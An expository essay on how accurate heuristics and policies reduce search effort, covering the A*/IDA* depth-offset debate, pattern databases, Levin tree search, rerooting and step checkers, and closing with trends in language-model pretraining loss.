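Single-player puzzles make this question easier to study than board games do. There is no opponent, every solution has a definite length, and the program's knowledge consists of a heuristic that estimates how many moves remain to the goal. Early analyses suggested that an accurate heuristic lowers the effective branching factor. In a 2001 paper, Korf, Reid and Edelkamp concluded that such a heuristic only reduces the search depth by a constant number of moves.

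### How A* and IDA* use an estimate

A*, a search algorithm from 1968, gives every position n that it reaches a score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of moves made so far and h(n) is the estimated number left. It repeatedly picks the position with the lowest score and expands it, which means generating every position one move away. It stops when the position it picks is the goal.

Manhattan distance, a common heuristic for sliding-tile puzzles, adds up the number of rows and columns between each tile and its goal square. The total is never more than the number of moves needed, because each move slides one tile by one square. A heuristic that never overestimates is called admissible, and it guarantees that A* finds a shortest solution. Most such heuristics are also consistent, meaning a single move never lowers the estimate by more than one.

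A* stores the positions it generates, so it can run out of memory on large puzzles. Korf's IDA* (iterative-deepening A*) needs very little memory because it follows one line of moves at a time, turning back when the score exceeds a limit. If a round finds no solution, IDA* raises the limit to the lowest score it rejected and starts again. The earlier rounds add only about 8% to the work on Rubik's Cube. But IDA* usually doesn't detect when two lines of moves lead to the same position, so it searches that position twice.

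Suppose the shortest solution has 18 moves. If a position 10 moves from the start has an estimate of 9, its score is 19 and the program can ignore it. If the estimate is 7, the score is 17 and the program must expand it, because it might lead to a 17-move solution. With a consistent heuristic, both algorithms must expand every position that scores less than the length of the shortest solution, and they may expand some with scores equal to it.

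### The argument for a lower base

The early analyses assumed a tree with b moves at every position and a single solution of d moves. A program that makes k wrong moves has to undo them before it can continue, so the shortest solution through its current position takes d + 2k moves. With a perfect heuristic, the position's score would also be d + 2k, and the program would reject every wrong move immediately.

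If the heuristic is always too low by a constant a, the score is d + 2k − a, and the program continues only while k is at most a/2. It searches up to about b^(a/2) useless positions at each of the d points where it can go wrong, so the total grows only in proportion to d. Pohl proved this in 1977, according to *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008). Gaschnig showed that the work is still polynomial if the error grows with the logarithm of the distance, and Pearl extended these results from the worst case to the average.

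An error proportional to the distance has a much larger effect. If the relative error is e and the program makes a wrong move with r moves left, the score is d + 2k − e(r + k), and the program continues while k is at most er/(2 − e). At the start r equals d, so the number of wasted positions grows as b^(ed/(2 − e)), which is the rate Gaschnig found. The work is still exponential, but the base is at most b^e instead of b.

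This reduction could be large for Rubik's Cube. The branching factor is about 13.35 when a program skips obviously redundant twists, and the median shortest solution is 18 moves. Without a heuristic, a search to that depth would cover about 10^20 positions. With a heuristic whose relative error is 10%, b^(ed) is 13.35^1.8, or about 106 positions. The effective branching factor falls to 1.3, so the computation needed to search without a heuristic would be enough to find solutions ten times as long.

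### The argument for a constant saving

Korf, Reid and Edelkamp objected that real puzzles have many solutions and that measuring a heuristic's error requires knowing the true distances, which take a lot of computation to find. They instead used the distribution of the heuristic's values, which a program can estimate from random positions.

Let N_i be the number of positions i moves deep in the tree without a heuristic, and let P(x) be the share of positions deep in the tree with an estimate of x or less. If the limit is c, IDA* expands a position i moves deep only if its estimate is at most c − i. The number of positions it expands is therefore

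N_0 P(c) + N_1 P(c−1) + … + N_c P(0).

Consistency ensures that the program never cuts off one of these positions by rejecting an earlier position on the same line. If N_i is b^i, the total can also be written as

b^c × (P(0) + P(1)/b + P(2)/b² + … + P(c)/b^c).

The part in brackets depends on the heuristic but barely changes as c grows, because the later terms are tiny. Raising the limit by one move therefore multiplies the work by b, just as it would without a heuristic. If the part in brackets equals b^(−k), the work is b^(c−k), so the heuristic reduces the effective depth by k.

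Korf, Reid and Edelkamp tested the formula on Rubik's Cube with a heuristic whose estimates never exceeded 11 moves. They ran complete searches at each limit, ignoring any solutions. The last column below gives the effective branching factor, calculated from the total using Eppstein's definition.

| Limit in moves | Predicted positions | Measured positions | Growth from previous limit | Base calculated from the total |
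|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 269,229 | 270,396 | 13.4 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 47,971,732 | 47,916,699 | 13.4 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 8,547,681,506 | 8,599,849,255 | 13.4 | 4.2 |
| 17 | 114,098,463,567 | 114,773,120,996 | 13.3 | 4.5 |

The predictions are accurate to within 1%. The growth from one limit to the next stays close to 13.35, while the base calculated from the total keeps rising towards it. This pattern is the sign of a depth offset described in the first section, and here k is about 7.2 moves. That is lower than the average estimate of 8.9 because the search discards positions with high estimates and continues from those with low ones, so it encounters low estimates unusually often.

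The formula also worked on sliding-tile puzzles, matching the results exactly for the Eight Puzzle (3 × 3) and usually coming within 1% for the Fifteen Puzzle (4 × 4). In *Recent Results from Analyzing the Performance of Heuristic Search*, Breyer and Korf (2008) extended the test to A* by counting each distinct position once. Their predictions for the Fifteen Puzzle were within 5% of the measurements with the Manhattan distance and within 10% with a more accurate heuristic. At a depth of 50 moves with the Manhattan distance, A* expanded 5.1 million positions and IDA* about 82 million, because A* detects repeated positions.

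Edelkamp reached the same conclusion by changing the weight of each move. Searching with a heuristic is equivalent to searching without one if each move has a weight of 1 plus the resulting change in the estimate. Under a perfect heuristic, a move towards the goal has a weight of 0 and a move away from it has a weight of 2. Over a line of moves, the changes add up to the last estimate minus the first. If the estimates have a fixed maximum, this difference cannot keep growing as the line gets longer.

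### Buying accuracy with memory

The Rubik's Cube heuristic came from pattern databases, tables that store exact solution lengths for a simplified puzzle. For example, a program can consider only the cube's eight corner pieces. They have 88,179,840 possible arrangements, and a search backwards from the solved state finds the number of moves needed to solve each one. Solving the whole cube takes at least as many moves as solving its corners, so the stored number is an admissible estimate.

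*Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997) combined this table with two tables for six edge pieces each and used the highest of the three values. The tables filled 82 megabytes and took about an hour to build. With them, IDA* found shortest solutions to random cubes for the first time. It solved ten cubes, which needed between 16 and 18 moves, and generated an average of 353 billion positions per cube. With an earlier heuristic based on the Manhattan distance, searching to 18 moves on the same computer would have taken more than 250 years.

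Korf also estimated how the saving grows with memory. If a puzzle has n positions, a typical solution has about log_b(n) moves, because that is the depth at which the tree becomes large enough to contain every position. By the same reasoning, a table with m entries gives an average estimate of about log_b(m). If the heuristic saves that many moves, the work is

b^(log_b(n) − log_b(m)) = n/m.

For the cube, this gives 250 billion positions, not far from the 353 billion Korf measured. Two errors in this calculation partly cancel, since real tables give higher estimates than log_b(m), but the search saves fewer moves than the average estimate. A later formula from Korf gives the fraction of the search that remains with a single table as (1 + log_b m)/m. For the corner table, this is about one part in 11 million, equivalent to reducing the depth by 6.3 moves.

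Doubling the memory therefore roughly halves the time, but adding one move to the average estimate takes about 13 times as much memory. By Korf's approximation, a single table would need n^0.9 entries for its average estimate to reach 90% of the solution length. For Rubik's Cube, that is almost 5 × 10^17 entries, nearly three billion times as many as Korf used.

Several small tables can be much more efficient if a program can add their values instead of taking the highest. The sum is admissible if each table counts only moves of its own pieces, so that no move counts twice. Breyer and Korf found that the reductions in search multiply if the parts are independent. Two tables that each cut the search to a thousandth would together cut it to a millionth. At the cube's branching factor, Korf's later formula implies about 4,200 entries for each of the two tables, but about 7 million for a single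 table with the same effect. The two tables' savings in depth add up, while the saving from a single table grows only logarithmically with its size.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle meets the independence condition because each disc can be on any peg wherever the others are, but the Fifteen Puzzle does not, because two tiles cannot occupy the same square. Breyer and Korf tested a pair of tables on the Fifteen Puzzle, one covering seven tiles and the other eight. At a depth of 50, IDA* expanded 884,000 positions, about a ninetieth as many as with the Manhattan distance. Treating the tables as independent would have predicted only 211,000. The number of positions expanded still multiplied by about 2.1 with each extra move of depth, so the better heuristic had increased the offset without changing the base.

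### Dinh's objections

In *Serious Flaws in Korf et al.'s Analysis on Time Complexity of A∗*, Dinh (2014) rejected both the theorem behind the formula and its interpretation.

The proof applies the distribution of estimates deep in the tree to every depth, but Dinh points out that the distribution can be quite different near the start. Zahavi, Felner and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting the Performance of IDA∗ using Conditional Distributions*, found that the formula can be very inaccurate for individual starting positions, although it works well when the starting positions follow the assumed distribution. They developed a replacement that accounts for where in the tree each estimate occurs.

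But the conclusion about a fixed heuristic does not depend on the disputed theorem. If no estimate exceeds 11, every position up to c − 11 moves deep has a score of at most c, so IDA* must expand at least about b^(c−11) positions to complete a round with limit c. The base cannot fall below b as c grows, however the estimates are distributed.

Dinh also argues that Korf, Reid and Edelkamp confuse two measures. The growth they use, from one limit to the next, can slightly exceed b, while an effective branching factor calculated from the total cannot. The measures do differ, as the table for Rubik's Cube shows, but the excess over b is negligible in a large search.

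Korf, Reid and Edelkamp let k in the bound b^(c−k) depend on the heuristic. This answers the objection that no single positive k works for every heuristic, which is true because a heuristic that nearly always returns zero saves almost nothing. Dinh adds, correctly, that an upper bound of b^(c−k) cannot exclude a lower base. For a heuristic with a fixed maximum, however, the lower bound of b^(c−11) does exclude it.

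The analysis covers only the worst case, in which the program expands every position whose score equals the solution length. This limitation matters little, because even if the program expanded none of those positions, it would still have to complete the previous round. That round takes about 1/b as much work, which is equivalent to searching one move less deep.

Dinh sees a contradiction in the experiments because some measured counts are higher than predicted. But Dinh reads each row as the number of positions at one depth, when it is the total for a complete search. The differences are also small enough to come from sampling and the formula's approximations. A stronger criticism is that each puzzle was tested with only one heuristic. The tests therefore show the effect of searching deeper with the same heuristic, but not the effect of keeping a heuristic equally accurate as solutions get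 longer.

### When accuracy keeps pace with distance

*On the Value of Good Advice* (Dinh et al., 2007) studies this second case without assuming a single solution. *The Time Complexity of A∗ with Approximate Heuristics on Multiple-Solution Search Spaces* (Dinh et al., 2012) is more general and shows why the base falls.

Suppose that an admissible heuristic is never too low by more than a fraction e. Take a position i moves from the start that is not on the way to any solution shorter than (1 + e)d. At least (1 + e)d − i moves remain, so its score is at least

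i + (1 − e)((1 + e)d − i) = (1 − e²)d + ei.

This is more than d when i is greater than ed. Beyond that depth, A* expands only positions that lead to solutions close to the shortest length. If there are N such solutions, A* expands at most about 2b^(ed) + dN positions in total. The base falls to b^e as long as N does not grow faster than b^(ed).

On Rubik's Cube, an error of 10% makes the first term about 212. The number of solutions is harder to know, but the search tree has about 3.3 × 10^21 sequences of 19 moves, and the cube has 4.3 × 10^19 positions. If the sequences are spread evenly, a typical position has about 80 solutions of 19 moves or fewer. The limit is then about 1,700 positions, mostly because of the extra solutions, compared with the 353 billion that Korf's program generated.

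Dinh and colleagues also show how their result follows from the growth rate in the opposing analysis. If a heuristic always returns at least 90% of the distance, the starting position scores at least 0.9d. The search does no work until the limit reaches that score, so at most 0.1d increases remain. Multiplying the work by b at each increase gives b^(0.1d). This is a rough calculation, because the work can grow faster in the first rounds. On the Twenty-Four Puzzle (5 × 5), where the limit rises two moves at a time, the work often grows more than tenfold per round instead of the expected 5.6-fold.

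Dinh and colleagues tested how a heuristic's accuracy affects the amount of search on the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. They used an approximation algorithm to set the heuristic's guaranteed accuracy. In one problem with 23 items, a search without a heuristic expanded 7.3 million positions. A heuristic with a guaranteed error of at most 75% reduced this to 772,000, and one with at most 50% reduced it to 5,600. In most problems of this type, the logarithm of the amount of search rose almost linearly with the permitted error, as the theory predicts.

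Accuracy helped much less in another type of knapsack problem, where each item's value equals its weight. In one case with 20 items, a heuristic with a 50% error guarantee reduced the work only from 901,000 positions to 731,000. The gain was probably small because many different selections can come close to the best total.

The researchers also tested partly filled Latin squares, grids in which every row and column must contain each number once. With 2n moves per position, the work grew roughly as (2n)^(0.8ed). They built these problems around known solutions so that they could calculate the true distance and reduce it by a chosen percentage. The experiment therefore shows how much work an accurate heuristic would save, but it doesn't provide a way to obtain one.

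### Nearly perfect heuristics that still fail

Helmert and Röger found problems in which A* does exponential work even when the heuristic's error is constant. In one, called Gripper, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. They assumed a heuristic that was one move too low everywhere except at the goal.

With four balls, A* must expand at least 125 of the 256 possible positions. With 16 balls, it must expand more than 5 million of about 10 million. If the heuristic's error is three moves, it must expand almost all of them. Each extra ball slightly more than doubles the number of positions A* must expand, with or without the heuristic.

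Pohl's result is for a tree with only one correct line, so it does not apply to Gripper. The robot can carry the balls in any order, so almost any set of balls could already be in the second room partway through a shortest solution. The heuristic can reject wasted moves, but an exponential number of positions can be reached without any. The dN term in Dinh and colleagues' bound covers this case.

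The same difficulty can arise without interchangeable objects. In another problem, a robot arm must move the top block of a tower to the bottom while keeping the others in order. With a heuristic that is off by one move, A* must expand at least 32 positions for five blocks, 17,045 for ten and 103 million for fifteen, because the number of ways to stack the remaining blocks temporarily grows rapidly.

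These results show limits on what heuristics alone can do, but they do not show that the problems are inherently exponential. If a program treats Gripper's balls as identical, it only has to track how many are in each room and can find a shortest solution in polynomial time. Programs that accept longer solutions solve the standard Gripper tasks in milliseconds. Much of A*'s work goes into proving that no shorter solution exists.

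### A fixed maximum or a fixed percentage?

The two sides mostly disagree about what stays fixed as problems grow. A heuristic that never returns more than 11 can return up to 61% of an 18-move distance but only 11% of a 100-move distance. Its relative accuracy keeps falling, so it saves only a constant depth. If a heuristic's relative error stays the same, the depth saved grows with the distance and the base falls, provided there are not too many near-optimal solutions.

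Sliding-tile puzzles allow a small test because the maximum Manhattan distance is higher on larger boards. The table combines Korf, Reid and Edelkamp's figures for three boards. The last column compares the depth saving with the average length of a shortest solution.

| Puzzle | Branching factor | Average solution | Average Manhattan distance | Moves saved | Share of depth saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
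| Eight | 1.73 | 22 | 14 | 9.2 | 42% |
| Fifteen | 2.13 | 52.5 | 37 | 25.9 | 49% |
| Twenty-Four | 2.37 | about 100 | 76 | about 49 | 49% |

On each board, the heuristic reduces the effective search depth by a constant amount. From one board to the next, this reduction grows almost in proportion to solution length, so the heuristic removes roughly half of the exponent, about as much as perfect move ordering does in alpha-beta. Three board sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the last figure is a prediction, since the full search would take about 50,000 years on the researchers' computer. But the results fit the view that the same heuristic can shorten the depth by a constant amount within one puzzle and lower the base across a family of puzzles.

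The choice of pattern databases matters for the same reason. *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains* (Helmert and Mattmüller, 2008) found that summing the estimates from several databases usually gives a total proportional to the true distance. Without summing, the estimates can be too low by arbitrarily large factors. A single database of fixed size cannot preserve its relative accuracy as the problem grows, but summing in estimates from databases for the new parts can.

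### Learned heuristics

DeepCubeA, a 2019 program, replaces the table with a neural network that learns to estimate the distance from a scrambled Rubik's Cube to the solved state. It uses these estimates in a version of A* that does not guarantee a shortest solution. For this puzzle, the network's estimates have a maximum, like the values in a table, so searching deeper with the same network would not lower the base.

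That limit matters little in practice, because every Rubik's Cube position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The network only has to be accurate over that range, and it doesn't need a separate entry for each arrangement. If it learns patterns that apply to many positions, it can be more accurate than a table of the same size. In this respect it could resemble the heuristics in Dinh and colleagues' theorem more than Korf's tables.

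Solving one size of puzzle cannot establish that resemblance. The relative error would have to stay roughly constant on larger puzzles at the positions the search visits. A low average error is not enough, because A* tends to expand positions whose estimates are too low. Learned estimates can also be too high. If they can be wrong by 10% in either direction, the exponent in Dinh and colleagues' bound doubles from 0.1d to 0.2d, and the solution may be up to 10% longer than necessary.

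The amount of training matters too. DeepCubeA was also applied to sliding-tile puzzles of several sizes, but with a separate network trained for each. If keeping the error at 10% takes exponentially more training as the puzzle grows, lowering the search base requires exponential work before the search begins, as it would with a single large table. A useful test would measure training, relative error and positions searched across several puzzle sizes while holding solution quality fixed. Programs that learn a policy instead of a distance need a different measure of accuracy, because a policy gives probabilities for moves and not an estimate of how many remain.

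## How accurate must a policy be to stop exponential growth?

The relevant measure of a policy's accuracy is the probability π that it gives to a complete solution, which is the product of the probabilities of all the moves in it. Levin tree search finds a solution of d moves after expanding at most about d/π positions. The branching factor does not appear in this bound. If a policy gives every correct move a probability of 90%, the bound for a d-move solution is the same whether the puzzle has three moves per position or 300.

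### How Levin tree search works

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapted the algorithm from a method that Levin published in 1973. It gives each position n the cost

d(n)/π(n),

where d(n) is the number of moves made so far and π(n) is the product of their probabilities. The algorithm always expands the position with the lowest cost.

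Suppose the first two moves of a line have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The ratio of depth to probability for the resulting position is 2/0.3, or about 6.7. An alternative first move with a probability of 0.1 has a ratio of 10, so the algorithm continues with the first line. If the next move in that line has a probability of 0.5, the ratio rises to 3/0.15, or 20, and the algorithm tries the alternative before extending the first line further.

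The depth is included because dividing by the probability alone could keep the program in one branch forever. If a branch has a probability of 1/2 and then continues forever with only one legal move at a time, its probability never falls. The program would then never try anything less likely. Including the depth makes the cost of such a branch keep rising.

The bound has a short proof. Let c = d/π be the cost of the solution. Costs never fall along a line, because each move adds to the depth and can't raise the probability. The next position on the way to the solution is therefore always available at a cost of c or less, so the algorithm expands no position with a cost above c before it reaches the solution.

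The expanded positions form a tree. If one of its lines ends after m moves with probability q, then m/q is at most c, so m is at most cq. Every expanded position except the start lies on at least one of these lines. Adding up their lengths gives

positions expanded ≤ sum of m ≤ c × (sum of q) ≤ c = d/π.

The last step holds because each position divides its probability among its moves, so the probabilities of all the lines sum to at most 1. The starting position adds one to the count.

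The policy alone leaves little room to improve on this bound. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) reports that Orseau and Lelis showed, in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021), that for any policy there are sets of problems on which every algorithm needs work proportional to d/π in the worst case.

### Perplexity as the base

If the policy gives each correct move probability p, then π = p^d and the bound is d × (1/p)^d, which grows exponentially with base 1/p. A policy with no knowledge gives each of b moves a probability of 1/b, so its base is b. The table shows the bound for three better policies. Its last column omits the factor d.

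| Probability of each correct move | Base | Bound for 20 moves | Bound for 100 moves | Depth with a billion positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 21 million | 1.3 × 10³² | 30 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 165 | 3.8 million | 197 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 24 | 273 | 2,062 |

Raising the policy's accuracy p from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the reachable depth by about ten, because log(1/p) is close to 1 − p when p is near 1, so cutting the error to a tenth cuts the logarithm of the base to about a tenth. Reaching 2,062 moves takes a billion positions at 0.99 but would take about 10⁹⁴ at 0.9. With the factor d included, the reachable depths are 149 and 1,345, a ratio of nine.

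Real policies are more confident about some moves than others. If the correct moves have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_d, their average log-loss is

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_d)/d.

Since 1/π = e^(Ld), the base of the exponential growth is e^L, which is called the perplexity. If we again ignore the factor d, a search of N positions can solve problems up to size log(N)/L.

A policy can predict most moves almost perfectly and still leave a large search if it makes a few confident mistakes. Log-loss penalises these mistakes heavily, while averaging the probabilities can hide them. Suppose a policy gives the correct move a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.01 the tenth time. The average probability is 0.892. A policy that gave every correct move that probability would have a base of 1.12, and 1/π would be about 92,000 for a 100-move solution. The uneven policy has a base of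 1.60, and its 1/π for the same solution length is 2.5 × 10²⁰.

The calculation also changes if a problem has many solutions. The bound for Levin tree search depends on a single solution, the one with the lowest ratio of length to probability. A program could instead make random attempts of up to d moves, choosing each move with the probability the policy gives it. If all the solutions of up to d moves have a total probability of S, the program needs 1/S attempts on average, or at most d/S moves. This equals the bound for Levin tree search when there is only one solution, and can be far lower when there are many. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a binary tree in which half the positions at depth d are solutions. With a uniform policy, Levin tree search expands at least 2^d positions, while random attempts succeed half the time.

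### How fast must the error shrink?

If the policy's error per move is fixed, however small, the amount of search still grows exponentially with the solution length d. The table shows 1/π, the exponential part of the bound, when the error depends on d instead.

| Error per move | 1/π for 100 moves | 1/π for 10,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 2.7 | 4.4 × 10⁴³ |
| 1/√d | 38,000 | 4.4 × 10⁴³ |
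| log(d)/d | 112 | 10,043 |
| 1/d | 2.7 | 2.7 |

If the error is c/d for a constant c, then (1 − c/d)^(−d) approaches e^c, and the total work grows only in proportion to d. Any error that shrinks towards zero as d grows makes growth slower than exponential, but an error of 1/√d still means about e^√d work, which soon becomes impractical. Keeping the work polynomial requires an error of no more than about log(d)/d. For problems ten times as long, the policy's error at each move therefore has to be almost ten times smaller. A similar requirement applies to heuristics, since the work also grows exponentially when their percentage error is fixed.

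Orseau and colleagues encountered the same condition when they tried to protect the search from overconfident policies. If a policy gives a necessary move almost no probability, the search may never reach the solution. One remedy is to reserve a small share of the probability at every position and divide it equally among the legal moves. A fixed share of 1% can multiply the work by 2.7 over 100 moves, but by 23,000 over 1,000. If the share is instead 1/(t + 1) at move t, following the original policy for all d moves multiplies the work by at most d + 1. Each time the search needs the reserve, the work grows by a further factor of about t + 1 times the number of legal moves.

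### Policy-guided search in Sokoban

Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can get permanently stuck against walls, so one bad push may make a level unsolvable. The policy was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for success).

A single random attempt per level using the policy solved 669 levels on average, and up to 200 attempts per level solved 881. Levin tree search solved all 1,000 with the same policy. It solved 88 with a uniform policy and a limit of 100,000 positions per level.

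The search expanded 6.6 million positions in total, but 998 of the levels accounted for only 2.7 million, and the other two accounted for the rest. This is consistent with the bound, because search effort depends exponentially on the total log-loss, and a few badly predicted moves can multiply it many times over. The policy had learned only from the easiest 65% or so of its training levels. Reserving 1% of the probability for other moves reduced the total to 5.0 million, even though it slightly increased the number of positions expanded on the easier levels. A conventional planning program that used a heuristic instead of a policy needed 3.2 million.

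Training took 3.5 billion steps, far more than any of these searches took. But according to the researchers, an exhaustive search of one level would reach a depth of only 16 moves in that many steps, and solutions usually have more than 30.

Orseau and Lelis later combined the two kinds of guidance in policy-guided heuristic search, which also has a guaranteed limit on the amount of work. They tested it on sliding-tile puzzles, Sokoban and a puzzle from the video game *The Witness*. In all three, it compared favourably in problems solved and search time with Levin tree search, several forms of A* and the PUCT rule used by AlphaZero.

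### Rerooting

The d/π bound multiplies the difficulty of every part of a solution. If each half of a solution has a probability of one in a million, the whole has a probability of one in a trillion. A program that could recognise the halfway point would need to search only about a million possibilities for each half.

Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, illustrate this with a binary tree 100 moves deep that contains a single solution. Without further information, finding it can take 2¹⁰⁰ steps. If 1,000 positions at depth 50 carry a visible mark (a "clue") and the solution lies below one of them, a program can find all the clues in about 2⁵⁰ steps and then search below each one. This takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ steps in the worst case, compared with about 10³⁰ without the clues.

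Their algorithm does this without knowing in advance where the clues are. It starts a new Levin tree search from every position it visits and divides its time among these searches according to weights set by a function called the rerooter. For example, the rerooter might give a weight of 1 to positions with clues and 0 to all others. If the algorithm visits q clues of equal weight, counting the start as one, the search from each clue gets 1/q of the total effort. The total work is then at most about q times the work needed for the hardest stage between consecutive clues on the way to the solution.

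For a policy with p = 0.9, the bound for a 100-move solution is 3.8 million positions without rerooting. With rerooting and a clue every ten moves, each stage takes at most 10/0.9¹⁰, or 29 positions. The bound is then 287 for ten clues, none misleading. Adding 990 misleading clues raises it to about 29,000. At around 131,000 clues, the bound is no better than without rerooting.

This example shows two conditions for an exponential speedup. Clues must appear regularly on the way to the solution, so that the stages do not get longer as the problem grows, and the number of misleading clues must not grow exponentially. If the total number of clues grows in proportion to d, so does the bound. In the worst case, misleading clues branch as fast as the tree, and rerooting gives no speedup.

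Orseau and colleagues also prove that misleading clues make more work for every algorithm. With at most *a* moves between clues in a binary tree, any program must visit at least (*q* + 1) × 2^(*a*−1) positions on average, even if it is given the locations of all the clues. Their algorithm comes within a factor of about four of this limit. It might never find the solution if there are infinitely many clues with equal weights. If later clues get less weight, it does at most a logarithmic factor more work than the Levin tree search bound.

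The 2024 paper leaves open how a program would learn to recognise clues. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, tried two signals. One was a learned heuristic, which gave more weight to positions that seemed closer to the goal. The other grouped connected positions into clusters and gave more weight to positions in small clusters, such as those in a newly entered room. They tested both, and a hybrid of the two, in Sokoban and three other domains:

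- In BoulderDash, the player collects diamonds to unlock an exit.
- In CraftWorld, the player turns raw materials into finished products and can waste them on the wrong item.
- In a grid version of the travelling salesman problem, the player visits every city and fails by returning to one too early.

The table shows the average number of positions four programs expanded on new problems. "PHS* with subgoals" is a form of policy-guided heuristic search that also generates intermediate targets.

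| Program | BoulderDash | CraftWorld | Sokoban | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted A* (heuristic only) | 481 | 1,888 | 1,201 | 180,381 |
| Levin tree search (policy only) | 195,451 | 306,224 | 1,914 | 217 |
| PHS* with subgoals | 360 | 1,413 | 1,631 | 46 |
| Hybrid rerooting | 93 | 1,348 | 1,736 | 56 |

In BoulderDash, plain Levin tree search solved only 10 of 100 problems, while rerooting solved all of them with far less work. Some of this difference comes from training, because programs that ran out of training time kept policies little better than guesses. Programs that used both a policy and a heuristic did well everywhere, while the heuristic alone did badly on the travelling salesman problem and the policy alone did badly in CraftWorld. Rerooting made little difference in Sokoban, and Tuero and colleagues suspect this is because Sokoban positions do not form such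 clear clusters.

They also made BoulderDash harder by adding more dirt, which is irrelevant to the task but greatly increases the number of possible positions. As dirt rose from 10% to 50% of the squares, the number of positions expanded in training with the heuristic rerooter rose from 18 million to 72 million. PHS* with subgoals needed 31 million at 10% dirt and 300 million at 20%. At 30%, it solved only 11 of 10,000 training problems before running out of time. Rerooting clearly scaled better, but the experiment varied the amount of clutter rather than the length of the solution, so it does not directly measure the base of the exponential.

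### Checking each step

The best possible clue would be a perfect test of whether a partial solution can still be completed. The program could then try the moves at each position until one passed, play it and never have to backtrack. It would need at most b tests per move, or b × d in total, instead of searching b^d sequences.

Such a test can be as hard as the original problem, since applying it to the starting position shows whether a solution exists. It also has to check more than whether a step is legal. A proof checker, for instance, can confirm that every line of a proof is valid even if those lines don't lead toward the theorem.

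A test that misses some dead ends can still help if it never rejects a good path. *Solving Witness Triangle Puzzles Faster with an Automatically Learned Predicate* (Stevens, Bulitko and Thue, 2023) describes a program that learned such a test for a puzzle in which the player draws a path across a grid. The triangles in a square show how many of its sides the path must use. An 8 × 8 grid has about 10¹⁵ possible paths. The program learned a rule for recognising paths that cannot be completed, and because people could read the rule, the researchers were able to prove that it never rejects a path that leads to a solution. With it, the search ran about six times as fast as with a rule they had written by hand. A sixfold speed-up at one range of sizes could be either a constant factor or a small reduction in the base of the exponential.

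Learned tests usually reject some good moves and accept some bad ones. Suppose each position has b moves, only one of which is correct, and the test wrongly accepts each bad move with probability f. If these errors are independent, each bad position has an average of fb successors that also pass. When fb is less than 1, the wrong branches soon die out, and the program examines only about (b − 1)f/(1 − fb) bad positions for each correct move. When fb is greater than 1, the number of bad positions grows exponentially with depth, with base fb.

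With 35 moves per position, the test therefore has to reject more than 34 out of every 35 bad moves. If it wrongly accepts 2% of them, the program expands about 2.3 bad positions for each good one, and the total work grows in proportion to d. If it wrongly accepts 10%, the work grows exponentially with base 3.5. Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a test that misses a flaw at one position may also miss it at the next ones. The wrong branches would then survive longer than calculated here.

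Wrongly rejecting good moves causes a different problem. If the test rejects 1% of them, a correct path of 100 moves survives 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 moves survives about once in 23,000 attempts. If each new attempt has fresh random errors, the expected number of attempts grows exponentially with path length, with a base of 1/0.99, exactly as for a policy with p = 0.99. To prevent this, the error must again shrink roughly as 1/d. Stevens and colleagues point out that it is safer to move rejected paths to the back of the queue than to discard them. The search can still find the solution, although it may take much longer.

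The same calculations apply to a language model that writes a solution one step at a time while another model checks each step. Going back to an earlier step can repair a mistake once the checker notices it, but the amount of search stays manageable only if the checker stops most bad branches before they multiply.

### Is the base falling for language models?

A language model is also a policy, because it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, and developers measure how well it does this using the average log-loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token. This is the same L as in the bound for Levin tree search, with a piece of text in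 place of a sequence of moves.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that progress in predicting data is central to progress in AI as a whole. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

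A fall of 0.156 in loss lowers the perplexity by 14%, and this reduction compounds with every token. For a 100-token passage with an average loss, it makes the exact text about six million times as probable, compared with nine times for a fall of 0.022. If finding a solution meant finding that exact text, the search would need about one six-millionth of the work.

Some of the acceleration may not be real. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the older models divided text into tokens differently, which can affect the average, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact, but thinks this unlikely. Ord also objects that newer models train more heavily on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their progress.

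Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found some evidence against that last objection. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on recent code, web pages and other text. The results for the three types of text correlated strongly, and the choice of type had little effect on the main findings.

The same study found that loss misses much of the improvement in models' capabilities. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point annual rise of the best open models. The main reason is probably better training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Reinforcement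 learning can make successful solutions more probable without improving a model's predictions of existing text. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and progress came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models.

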